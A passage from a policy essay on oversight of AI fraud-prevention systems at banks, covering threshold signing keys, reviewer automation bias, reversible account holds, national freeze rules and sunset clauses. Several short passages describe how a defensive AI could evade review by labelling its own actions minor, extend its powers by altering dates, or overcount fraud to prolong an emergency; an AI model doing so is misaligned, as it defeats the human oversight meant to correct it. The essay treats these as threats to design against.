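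The six cyber agencies' advice to have several agents approve moderate-risk actions therefore helps only if those agents get their information separately. The same Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that one compromised agent can spread false information and exploit the trust between agents, including how they reach agreement. Jing did not study collusion between agents, so the results don't show how well the design would withstand collusion.

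Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they run on the same model. If one copy mistakes an unusual but honest payment for theft, the next probably will too, because both learned from the same data. Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that on one benchmark, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes. These were test questions, not fraud cases, but a bank should not assume that a second model's errors are unrelated to the first's.

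A gate that follows fixed rules avoids this problem because no model decides what it approves. It can reliably block a hold that is too long or that covers a protected account. Fixed rules are not enough to determine whether a customer who has just sold a house is a thief, so a bank also needs another source of judgment, usually a person.

### Keys with several holders

With a human-held key, the payment system does not carry out an AI's order to freeze, for example, 4,000 accounts until a person signs it. If only one person holds a key, criminals need to bribe or threaten only that person. A threshold scheme addresses this by giving keys to n people and requiring any k of them to sign.

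One way to build such a scheme is to split a secret number, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two holders recover the secret, the bank draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the holders' points are 10, 13, 16 and so on. The holders of 10 and 13 can work out the slope and step back to 7. The holder of 10 alone learns nothing, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. To require three holders, the bank uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that anyone with too few shares learns nothing.

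To use a split secret, the holders must put it back together on a computer, and whoever controls that computer could copy it. In other schemes, each holder signs separately and the payment system counts the signatures.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows what a threshold can achieve. Suppose a bank has five holders, each of whom wrongly approves a bad request 10 percent of the time. If all five vote and they judge independently, the chance that at least three approve it is:

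10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9 percent, less than a tenth of one holder's error rate. Now suppose the bank has an 80 percent chance of reaching each holder in time. The same formula with 0.8 and 0.2 gives a 94 percent chance of reaching at least three. Raising the threshold makes wrongful approvals rarer but also makes it harder to act.

| Signatures required | Bad request approved | Enough holders reachable |
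|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Key holders can also refuse justified requests. If each reachable holder does so one time in ten, a justified freeze passes the 3-of-5 rule only 86 percent of the time.

The low error rate depends on the holders judging independently. If all five follow the same AI summary's recommendation, and it is wrong 10 percent of the time, the panel is wrong 10 percent of the time too. Partial dependence also raises the error rate. If the summary misleads all five holders in 5 percent of cases, and their other, independent mistakes bring each one's total error rate to 10 percent, the panel errs about 5.1 percent of the time. Adding more holders would barely help, because nearly all the panel's errors come from the summary.

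The cryptography still protects against theft in that case, since a thief would need three credentials. But it cannot make the holders disagree, and it gives no protection against an official who appoints all five. Any rule for joint approval has this weakness, including the ones Forethought proposes for military orders.

### The internet's root key

A threshold scheme has protected the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, since 2010. According to ICANN (2026), the nonprofit that coordinates the system, computers use a key at the top of it to verify that an answer is legitimate and that nobody changed it on the way. Anyone who misused this root key could make forged answers look genuine.

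IANA, the part of ICANN that operates the key, sets out the rules in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Turning on the device that contains the key takes three of seven outside officers, none of whom may be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary that runs the key, or Verisign, the company that works with them on the root. IANA has split the key that encrypts the backups into seven shares, five of which are needed to rebuild it, so that no person or organization ever holds all of it.

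Staff and officers use the DNS root key only at a ceremony. The Register (2020) reported that representatives from a worldwide pool of 14 fly in and pass fingerprint and retinal scanners. Each has a physical key to a safe deposit box that holds an electronic card, and together the cards activate the signing device. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) adds that the participants follow a detailed script, and witnesses write their initials and the time of each step on it. Verisign prepares the request and IANA signs it, so the proposer and the approver are separate organizations.

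Outsiders can check the result. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, footage from three cameras and the logs of the signing computer and device for a ceremony in August 2026. IANA (2026) also announced the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception. Such an audit tests whether staff followed their controls, and could miss a weakness in the controls. The system also handled a difficult change in October 2026, when ICANN replaced the root key after more than two years of preparation. The switch went as planned, though ICANN was assessing reports of effects on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry.

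Despite this success, key holders might not be able to approve account freezes one at a time. IANA's rules allow 30 days' notice for a ceremony, and the August ceremony was scheduled to last four hours. Its participants also had to decide whether a request really came from Verisign, which is easier than deciding whether the evidence against thousands of people is good enough to approve a mass freeze.

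What the DNS root's key holders sign may be the more useful precedent. About every three months, they approve a lesser key that Verisign then uses for routine signing, so they don't have to approve each change to the root. Each approval lasts at most 21 days, so the ceremony produces a series covering the months ahead. A bank could have its key holders approve a fraud system's rules and caps each quarter, and let the system place individual holds within them. The holders would decide few enough questions to study each one, and the system would still act in seconds. However, the holders would have no say over a wrongful hold that stayed within the rules.

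*Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reported that in April 2020 ICANN's board saw a high risk of widespread outages if the pandemic left too few people able to meet, and that parts of the internet might have stopped working in July. One option was to use the key holders' credentials without them present. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

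ICANN held its key-signing ceremony despite the COVID-19 pandemic, with precautions. ICANN's *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) describes a plan for four holders to send their credentials to four surrogates in the Los Angeles area. The surrogates were staff of ICANN and its subsidiary, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The holders took part remotely, and ICANN streamed the event. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) explains that the ceremony would produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

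For one ceremony, staff of the organization that the holders were supposed to check had the holders' credentials, though nothing suggests that anyone misused the key. The holders could still have objected publicly to what they saw, but they could no longer have stopped the ceremony by staying away. A single event had also kept everyone from traveling at once, and the 94 percent figure leaves out failures of that kind. A cyberattack that cut off the phones of a bank's five key holders would also make them all unavailable at once, possibly just when the bank needed them.

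### What reviewers catch

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice "automation bias". In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they had learned were completely reliable, contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

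Research on public officials is more mixed. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. He also warned that a human reviewer can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no automation bias among more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, who were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. They may have been unusually wary, because the experiment came shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to police childcare benefits.

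The most encouraging case comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, which someone who sees only an AI's summary of a suspicious payment would lack.

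Approving hundreds of small requests also causes approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this is not an error rate, but a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

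Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands overall. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers added very little to the automated check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught 13.6 percent of commands overall, but only 5 percent of those the automated check missed. The human and automated checks therefore tended to miss the same commands, as key holders who read the same summary would.

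Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated but had no code or money of their own at risk, and a fraud specialist with years of practice might do much better. Planning on a reviewer who catches 90 percent of bad requests, as the illustrative key holders did, would still be unwise without measuring the reviewer's actual catch rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

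In the same product, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected some plans only because they preferred another approach, so the figure does not show that they caught dangerous ones. It suggests that people consider requests more carefully when they are rare and each describes a whole piece of work. This is consistent with the root-key ceremonies, where a few people make a few large decisions with plenty of preparation.

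### A day of 20,000 holds

Paul Chang, who heads the payment networks business at Amazon Web Services, thinks AI can gather evidence and prepare fraud cases, but that human analysts should keep authority over the decisions, PYMNTS reported in October 2026. How practical this is depends on the number of cases. Suppose a large bank's AI places 20,000 holds a day and a person spends three minutes on each:

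20,000 × 3 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours = 125 eight-hour shifts

If three people had to approve every hold, the bank would need 375 shifts. These figures allow for no breaks and assume that alerts arrive evenly, though a real attack could bring most of them in one hour. Each reviewer would see 160 cases per shift and reach the fiftieth after two and a half hours. If bank staff tire as Anthropic's testers did, most of the reviews done in the 125 shifts would catch little.

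A bank could instead review a random sample. Checking 200 of the 20,000 holds takes ten hours of work. If 1 percent of the holds are wrongful, the sample has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one. But the reviewer must also recognize that the hold is wrongful. With the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, the chance of discovering a wrongful hold falls to about 24 percent a day, and the bank would need around ten days of sampling to raise the cumulative chance above 90 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal a faulty rule that affects many customers. It is a poor defense against a single freeze of an opposition party's account, which has a 1 percent chance of being in the sample. Because the review happens after a hold is placed, sampling suits only holds that the bank can lift without lasting harm.

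Another answer is to require a person's approval only above a threshold. If 5 percent of the holds exceed it, the bank needs about six reviewer shifts a day, or 25 if reviewers spend four times as long on each case. It is hard to decide what the threshold should measure. A dollar amount is easy to measure but misses a $900 hold that stops a family from paying rent. Eisenach and colleagues let agents act alone when the software can undo the action or has limited its reach in advance, and reserve human review for the rest. A bank would probably need to combine this with a list of sensitive accounts, such as those of political parties, newspapers and courts. It would also have to count related actions together, or a thousand small freezes that amount to a large one could pass without review. The AI should play no part in deciding which requests exceed the threshold, since it could avoid review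 by classifying its own as minor.

Giving reviewers independent evidence is the best way to counter automation bias, but also the most expensive. A reviewer might phone the customer, or look at the payment history and reach a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing every hold would need 625 shifts a day, while reviewing 200 would need about six. For a mass freeze, different key holders could examine different samples of the accounts, so that they would not all rely on the same misleading summary.

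A bank can test whether these checks work by doing what Anthropic did and occasionally inserting a request that reviewers ought to refuse. It can then measure how often its reviewers approve bad requests and whether several of them make the same mistake. If a panel of five approves planted requests as often as one person does, the extra signatures delay decisions without stopping more bad requests.

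## Whether defensive actions can be undone in time

If reviewers miss most wrongful requests, a bank needs a way to correct its mistakes afterwards. Undoing an action is easier than repairing the harm it caused. A bank can unfreeze a shop's account with one command, but that does not bring back the customers the shop lost while it could not take payments.

### From a delayed payment to the use of force

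Defensive actions vary in how much they take away and how much a reversal can give back.

| Action | What the person loses meanwhile | What may remain after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed payment | The use of one payment | Late fees or a missed deadline |
| Hold on one sum | That money | Unpaid bills, if the sum was most of the balance |
| Frozen account | Everything in the account, including new wages | Missed rent, failed payments, lost customers |
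| Closed account | The account and every arrangement tied to it | A fraud marker that other banks can see |
| Detention | Liberty | Lost time, and perhaps a lost job |
| Use of force | Health or life | Injury or death |

The order is only approximate, since a day's delay to a house purchase can do more harm than a week's freeze on an unused savings account. Timing also matters when the power to freeze accounts is abused. A political party whose account was frozen for the last week of a campaign could not spend that money before the vote, even if it later got all of it back.

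Several measures make it easier to undo an AI's hold on a customer's money. Suppose a bank's AI is about to hold $900. The payment system first records the customer's balance, limits and scheduled payments, so that staff know what to restore. It releases the money at a set time unless a person extends the hold. The bank tells the customer about the hold and offers a quick appeal to someone who can lift it. If the hold was a mistake, the bank reruns any failed payments and pays the resulting charges. The bank also needs to limit renewals by the AI, which could otherwise place the same hold again each time it expired.

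### Thailand's wide net

In September 2025, holds on bank transactions in Thailand proved easier to place than to lift. An emergency decree required banks to halt transactions linked to suspected mule accounts, according to The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025). That month, officials and banks traced stolen money further than before, into the accounts of people who had received it from mules.

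Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of Thailand's central bank, the Bank of Thailand, said in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) that scam victims took about 20 hours on average to realize what had happened and report it. By then, she said, the criminals had moved or spent the money, so officials took broad action to recover as much as they could.

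The freezes affected shopkeepers because criminals had started to launder money by buying goods. Gangs had once passed money through several mule accounts and then converted it into cryptocurrency. According to The Nation's *Cyber police to revise account freezing criteria following social outcry* (2025), they now used mule accounts to buy goods for resale, at first from large retailers and later from small vendors. An honest vendor could therefore receive stolen money in an ordinary sale. In The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), the head of the cybercrime police said that banks also automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources. Officials did not attribute the freezes to AI, but a defensive AI that traced money in the same way would have frozen the same vendors' accounts.

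Over the weekend of September 13 and 14, complaints from vendors and workers spread across social media. People lined up at cash machines to withdraw their money before their accounts could be frozen. A satay seller and a chicken-rice shop in different cities put up signs refusing bank transfers. Market vendors in Surin province were worried too, but kept accepting QR-code payments because most of their customers no longer carried cash.

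Banks had suspended about 10,000 accounts in the week before, which officials said was not a significant increase. People may have panicked less because of the number of freezes than because nobody could tell who would be next. The digital ministry insisted that banks were holding only the suspicious sums and that the rest of each account still worked. But police had sometimes ordered banks to hold more than an account contained, which left the account with a negative balance and had the same effect on its owner as a freeze.

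The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) described changes that officials announced on September 15. Banks would hold only the disputed sum, for at most seven days, and release it if police found no new evidence. They would notify customers the same night. People whom reviewers cleared would get their money back within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. The central bank was also developing a way to release innocent people's money before they complained. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) reported that reviewers would work in three rounds a day and give priority to merchants and to accounts with small balances.

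It is unclear how many of the suspended accounts belonged to innocent people. The Nation reported that officials reviewed about 100 complaints and released only 11 of the accounts, because most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money. Pattaya Mail quoted Daranee as blaming "verification limitations" for the low number. An honest vendor who had sold something to a launderer would also have a direct link to the money, so the figure does not show that the other 89 or so complainants were criminals.

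The wider damage faded quickly. In Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), the central bank confirmed that people had withdrawn cash because they feared account freezes, and reported that payments had returned to normal by October. Faster releases probably helped, though people may also have stopped worrying as news coverage declined.

### Thai losses and freezes in 2026

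Reported scam losses in Thailand then fell sharply. Thairath Online's *Scammer Threats Persist* (2026) gives losses of 39 billion baht for 2024, 32 billion for 2025 and 9.3 billion (about $280 million) for the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 16 billion, half the 2025 total. Reported cases rose over the same period, from about 685 to 900 a day, so the average loss per case fell by more than half. In Thai PBS World's *Police bust 27 suspected scam locations in 11 provinces*, a senior police officer gave a larger drop, from about 100 million baht a day to 30 million.

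But many victims never report a scam. A survey estimate in The Thaiger's *Asia scam losses hit US$136.5 billion as gangs turn to AI* (2026) put Thai consumers' losses at 65.9 billion baht over the past year, several times the reported figure. It is also hard to credit the holds with the decline, because Thailand made many other changes. The Nation reported in June that the government had limited each person to five SIM cards and linked scam-reporting systems directly to banks. From October 2025 to June 2026, authorities also closed more than 351,000 mule accounts and arrested more than 29,000 suspects, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026).

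None of these figures measures wrongful freezes, and at least one prominent case came after the reforms. In February 2026 scammers used the bank account number of a charity run by the actress Panadda Wongphudee to win their victims' trust. The authorities froze the charity's accounts and then Panadda's own. In Thairath Online's *Cyber Police Explain Account Freezing of Bum Panadda* (2026), police explained that when victims complain about a suspected mule, banks immediately freeze every account linked to that person's identity card. The police had recovered all the victims' money, but they acknowledged that innocent account owners had to come forward and prove their innocence. Two weeks later Panadda still could not use any accounts or credit cards. She complained in Thairath Online's *Boom Panadda Shocked by Exploding Surin Ammunition Depot* (2026) that a freeze takes two minutes to impose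 and two weeks or more to lift.

The promise of release within hours covered people further along the money trail, but not anyone the authorities treated as a mule. Draft rules from August 2026 would make the consequences of that classification even more severe. They would suspend a mule's accounts at every bank, bar the person from opening new ones, and freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had complained, according to Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds via AMLO* (2026). A government spokeswoman conceded that the measures might affect innocent people and told those affected to call a hotline.

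Disputes over who owns the frozen money can take even longer. Refund rules that took effect the same month give victims 90 days to claim money, account owners 90 days to object, and anyone unhappy with the result 30 days to go to court, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Establishes New Refund Process for Victims of Tech Crimes* (2026).

### Payment rules in the UK, Singapore and Brazil

The UK's rule applies before the money leaves, which makes a mistake easier to correct. Banks must normally complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they have been allowed up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). The maximum delay is four business days, much longer than the 20 hours that Thai victims took on average to report a scam.

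The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, set out the conditions for delaying a suspicious payment in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A bank needs facts to support its suspicion, and it is not enough that a payment is unusual. The bank must find those grounds by the end of the next business day, and may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason, unless that would be unlawful or the payer may be complicit. It must send the payment as soon as it establishes that the payment is legitimate.

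Under the rule, the bank pays any interest and charges that the delay causes, even if its suspicion was reasonable, but it does not cover wider losses such as a missed investment. A family whose house purchase collapsed because the bank held their deposit would probably recover only a small part of their losses.

The UK's results are encouraging but provide little evidence about the effect of the delays. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, studied scams in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The value of these scams was about 21 percent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier attributes much of the fall to a rule that requires banks to reimburse most victims, which began three weeks before the delay law. A Frontier presentation lists the delay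 law as outside the evaluation's scope, so the 21 percent figure doesn't measure that law's effect. Frontier also found that stronger fraud controls had made some payments slower or more difficult, but it found limited evidence of serious harm to consumers or businesses.

Singapore has a stronger measure for victims who insist on paying. Under its Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, police can order banks to restrict a person's transactions if they reasonably believe the person is about to pay a scammer and other attempts to stop them have failed. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, by up to 30 days each time. The person can ask for access to money to live on. They can appeal only to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, so the process can correct an honest mistake quickly but is a poor way to challenge the police themselves.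 The law's effect on crime is hard to isolate, because reported scam losses had already fallen by about 13 percent in the first half of 2025, before it took effect.

Brazil tries to recover money after a fraudulent payment has gone through. In November 2021, its central bank added a return mechanism to Pix, the national instant-payment system. A victim has 80 days to complain to their bank, which alerts the recipient's bank. That bank blocks whatever is left in the account, and the two banks then have seven days to decide whether there was fraud. The mechanism originally covered only the first account to receive the money, so a thief could defeat it by forwarding the money immediately. In its early years, victims got back less than a tenth of what they claimed. Brazil has since extended the search to later accounts, which may recover more money but also raises the risk of harming innocent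 recipients, as happened in Thailand.

### Using AI to slow payments down

The evidence from Brazil and Thailand suggests that a short delay before a payment is more useful than a long search after it. In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) base their strategy on this idea. They argue that AI is most valuable in fraud prevention when it detects uncertainty early and slows a risky payment so that a person has time to judge it. Jagtiani works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, but the paper does not represent the bank's views. Some criminals who impersonate executives get a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact, so even an accurate warning an hour later would come too late to stop it.

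Jagtiani and colleagues propose a dashboard that marks a payment yellow or red when its size, recipient or timing looks risky. Staff must then confirm the payment by callback before they release the money, which adds about three minutes. Some legitimate large payments that used to clear in a few minutes might take 15 to 20. The plan also calls for banks to slow down when models disagree. If one model classifies a payment as safe and another does not, the bank can pause the payment without first deciding which model is right.

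This plan is a compromise between supporters of fast authority and supporters of narrow authority. The AI can act within seconds but can only impose a delay, so a mistake holds up an honest customer for a few minutes. But the plan is untested, and its main figures come from a hypothetical bank. The paper cites a 20 percent drop in UK scam cases in 2024 as support, but losses fell by only 2 percent that year, and the UK's longer delays began in the last two months of the year.

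The delay also has to be long enough for someone to learn something new. Twenty minutes is enough to phone an executive and discover that the request was fake. It is probably too short for someone who needs most of a day to start doubting a fraudulent investment. According to CryptoPotato's *Thailand Freezes 10,000 Crypto Mule Accounts*, Thai cryptocurrency exchanges lock transfers of 50,000 baht (about $1,500) or more for 24 hours and require further identity checks, including a video call. Criminals responded by recruiting new people to open accounts.

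### How many holds hit innocent people

Even a good detection system will stop many honest customers, because there are so many more of them than criminals. Suppose a bank has 1.8 million accounts, criminals use 1 percent of them, and its AI flags 1 percent. There are then 18,000 criminal accounts and 18,000 flags. If the AI catches 44 percent of the criminal accounts, a rate taken from a study of federated detection, the flags divide as follows:

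correct flags = 0.44 × 18,000 = 7,920

false positives = 18,000 − 7,920 = 10,080

More than half of the flagged customers are innocent, even though the AI wrongly flags fewer than 6 in every 1,000 honest customers. That share rises as crime gets rarer. If criminals used only 0.1 percent of the accounts, an AI that caught every one of them with the same 18,000 flags would still flag 16,200 innocent people, or 90 percent of the total. Jagtiani and colleagues assume the same share of false alarms at their hypothetical bank.

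The harm these mistakes do depends on how quickly the bank releases the accounts. If it froze the 10,080 innocent customers' accounts for four hours each, the customers would lose 1,680 days of access in total. If the freezes lasted two weeks, as Panadda's did, the total would be 141,120 days.

A fast appeal achieves this only for customers who complete it. In Thailand, more than 1,300 people had asked officials to release an account by mid-September 2025, but only 300 had provided the necessary information. Some of the others may have been mules who did not want to identify themselves. But if innocent customers completed appeals at the same rate, about 2,330 of the 10,080 would get their accounts back within hours, and about 7,750 would wait for the freeze to expire. Automatic release would therefore help more than three times as many people as the appeal.

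### Harm that money could not repair

Two government systems show how an action can be formally reversible and still ruin someone. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a program that looked for benefit fraud and could find a person guilty without staff examining the case. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could appear to have been earning while claiming.

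MiDAS sent questionnaires to people it had flagged for possible fraud, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. People had a right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline.

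The agency later reviewed about 40,000 findings that the program had made alone and concluded that about 85 percent were wrong. Where staff had been involved, the error rate was still 44 percent. Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. By then some of the accused had gone through bankruptcy, which a later refund could not undo.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had worse consequences, although officials made the decisions. For years the tax authority accused parents of fraud over small errors, such as a missing signature, and made them repay a whole year's benefits or more. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose applications for review, and one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021)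 that officials reviewing a high-risk application were not told why the model had selected it.

In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. It promised each victim at least €30,000, but assessing tens of thousands of claims took years. Parents had meanwhile lost homes, jobs and marriages. Authorities had also taken more than a thousand children of affected families into care, although Statistics Netherlands later found no evidence that the scandal had made this more likely.

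Both governments could return money, but neither had a rule that stopped the harm while a case was in doubt. In Michigan, a person who did not reply was treated as a fraudster. Under automatic release, the action would have ended even without a reply, unless an official could justify continuing it. A short expiry time would also have exposed the errors sooner, because staff would have had to look at the evidence within days.

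### How criminals use the way back

Criminals can also exploit any process that returns money to innocent people. In a common Brazilian scam, a criminal sends someone a Pix payment and claims it was a mistake. The recipient sends the money back as a new payment. The criminal then reports the original payment as fraud and may get the money a second time through Pix's return mechanism. UK banks face a similar problem with customers who falsely claim to be scam victims to collect a reimbursement.

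Automatic release helps criminals who can wait. Suppose the bank in the earlier example releases every hold after seven days unless investigators justify keeping it, and they do so for 80 percent of the 7,920 criminal accounts. The bank would release the other 1,584 accounts, which at $2,000 each would give criminals about $3.2 million. Investigators would probably do worse during a surge, and Thai authorities were already receiving more than 1,000 new fraud cases a day in September 2025. A longer limit would release fewer criminal accounts, but every innocent customer who did not appeal would wait longer.

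The bank can reduce this problem by considering the size of the sum and the evidence when deciding whether to release money. It could return $100 to a food stall after a few hours and require a video call before releasing $50,000. The notice to the customer can explain how to appeal without revealing which pattern triggered the hold, since a gang that learned the pattern would avoid it. AI-generated faces and documents will make video calls and document checks less reliable, so a bank may prefer evidence that is harder to fake, such as years of ordinary sales.

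A bank that wrongly holds a payment can still return the money, but if it wrongly releases one, the money may be out of reach within minutes. Indonesia had frozen about 703,000 accounts by the end of September and recovered $11.4 million for victims, or about $16 per frozen account, according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia, Thailand step up efforts to trace, recover scam proceeds*. Because a wrongful hold is easier to undo, an AI can be allowed to delay a suspicious payment on fairly weak evidence. A long freeze needs stronger evidence, because after a few days the customer has losses that the bank can't undo by returning the money.

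## Whether emergency powers end when they should

Even after a bank lifts a wrongful freeze, the emergency rule still allows it to freeze the account again the next morning. A sunset clause gives that power an end date.

Most laws last until a legislature repeals them, according to the British magazine Prospect, so opponents of a power have to win a vote to end it. A sunset clause sets a date when the power expires unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. The Sedition Act of 1798, which the government used to prosecute its critics, had such a clause and expired as intended on March 3, 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency.

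### How an expiry date works

In the simplest design, an emergency power expires on a set date, and the government must pass a new law to get it back. Other designs let the legislature extend the power. Global Democracy Coalition's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* distinguishes positive authorization, where a power continues only if the legislature votes for it, from negative authorization, where it continues unless the legislature votes against it. Negative authorization is a much weaker check because a busy or frightened legislature may do nothing.

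A clause can also require an independent report before the vote. Many US states review their agencies this way. According to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, legislative staff or state auditors collect data and interview officials, typically every four to twelve years. A fraud emergency would need much more frequent reviews.

A cap on renewals goes further. Singapore caps renewals of its orders restricting a scam victim's transactions, so none can run longer than 180 days. But a cap ends the power even if the danger continues, and officials can easily get around it if they can issue a new order.

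### Expiry built into the software

A defensive AI could keep acting after its legal authority expires. To prevent this, engineers can put the expiry date into the credential that the system needs in order to act. Suppose a legislature allows a national fraud system to freeze accounts for 90 days. Three of five key holders sign a delegation that names the system, the permitted actions, the caps and the last valid day. Each bank's payment system checks the signature and the date before it carries out a freeze. On day 91 it rejects every freeze request, and nobody has to order a shutdown. The key holders may sign a new delegation only after the legislature votes to renew the power. The holders of the internet's root key already give Verisign time-limited approvals like this. Such delegations rank above the short-lived credentials that an agent receives for a single task.

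The AI must not be able to extend its own emergency powers. An agent with administrator access might set a server's date back, but the banks can guard against this by taking the time from several outside sources. If the agent edits the last valid day, the signature no longer matches, because it covers the date. The agent also can't sign its own extension, because humans hold the signing keys.

An AI could also prolong its authority by influencing the evidence used to renew it. If lawmakers renew an emergency power whenever fraud remains high, and the AI decides which payments count as fraud, it can make the emergency appear to continue by overcounting fraud. Someone else should therefore measure the fraud, for example through victim surveys.

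Expiring credentials give less protection against a government that owns the whole system, since it could order engineers to delete the date check, as happened to the warrant check in Mali. Doing this quietly would be harder if every bank ran its own check.

When an emergency power expires but nobody dismantles the system built under it, the software, data and staff remain. Two French cases show how tempting it can be to use them. An official inspection confirmed that French police had used Briefcam, video software capable of facial recognition, outside the law from 2015 to 2023, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). In Aulnay-sous-Bois, near Paris, the mayor tested AI video analysis from 2021 and had to stop in 2023. Boursorama's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*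 reported that the town still has 550 cameras and that the mayor plans to restart the analysis as soon as the law allows. With the cameras still in place, the town would have little to rebuild.

Leftover data can do harm even after the software is turned off. For example, a bank could keep turning away everyone on an expired list of suspected money mules. Staffing can also make it hard to let a power expire. If a bank has dismissed its fraud reviewers because the AI does their work, lawmakers will have to choose between renewing the AI's authority and leaving the bank with almost no defense against fraud.

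### What researchers know about renewal

There is little research on whether sunset clauses end powers. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, the legal scholar Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) noted that there were few empirical studies. The foreword to a report by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) made the same point. It is hard to find a study that counts how many of a sample of security powers ended on time, so nobody can quote a reliable renewal rate.

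When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it set 16 of the law's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the law passed. This is one famous law and may not be typical.

Sunset clauses can also affect whether a law passes in the first place, which counting renewals doesn't measure. According to the foreword to the report by Molloy and colleagues, a clause can help a controversial law pass by reassuring critics that they will get another chance to oppose it. Some temporary powers might therefore never have existed without a sunset clause. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, found no earlier study that had prospectively tested whether a clause changes people's support for a law.

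A vote to renew emergency powers does not guarantee that anyone examined them closely. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that a British parliamentary committee spent 32 minutes debating a five-year renewal of powers to restrict terrorism suspects. It also says that Parliament often gets too little information to decide.

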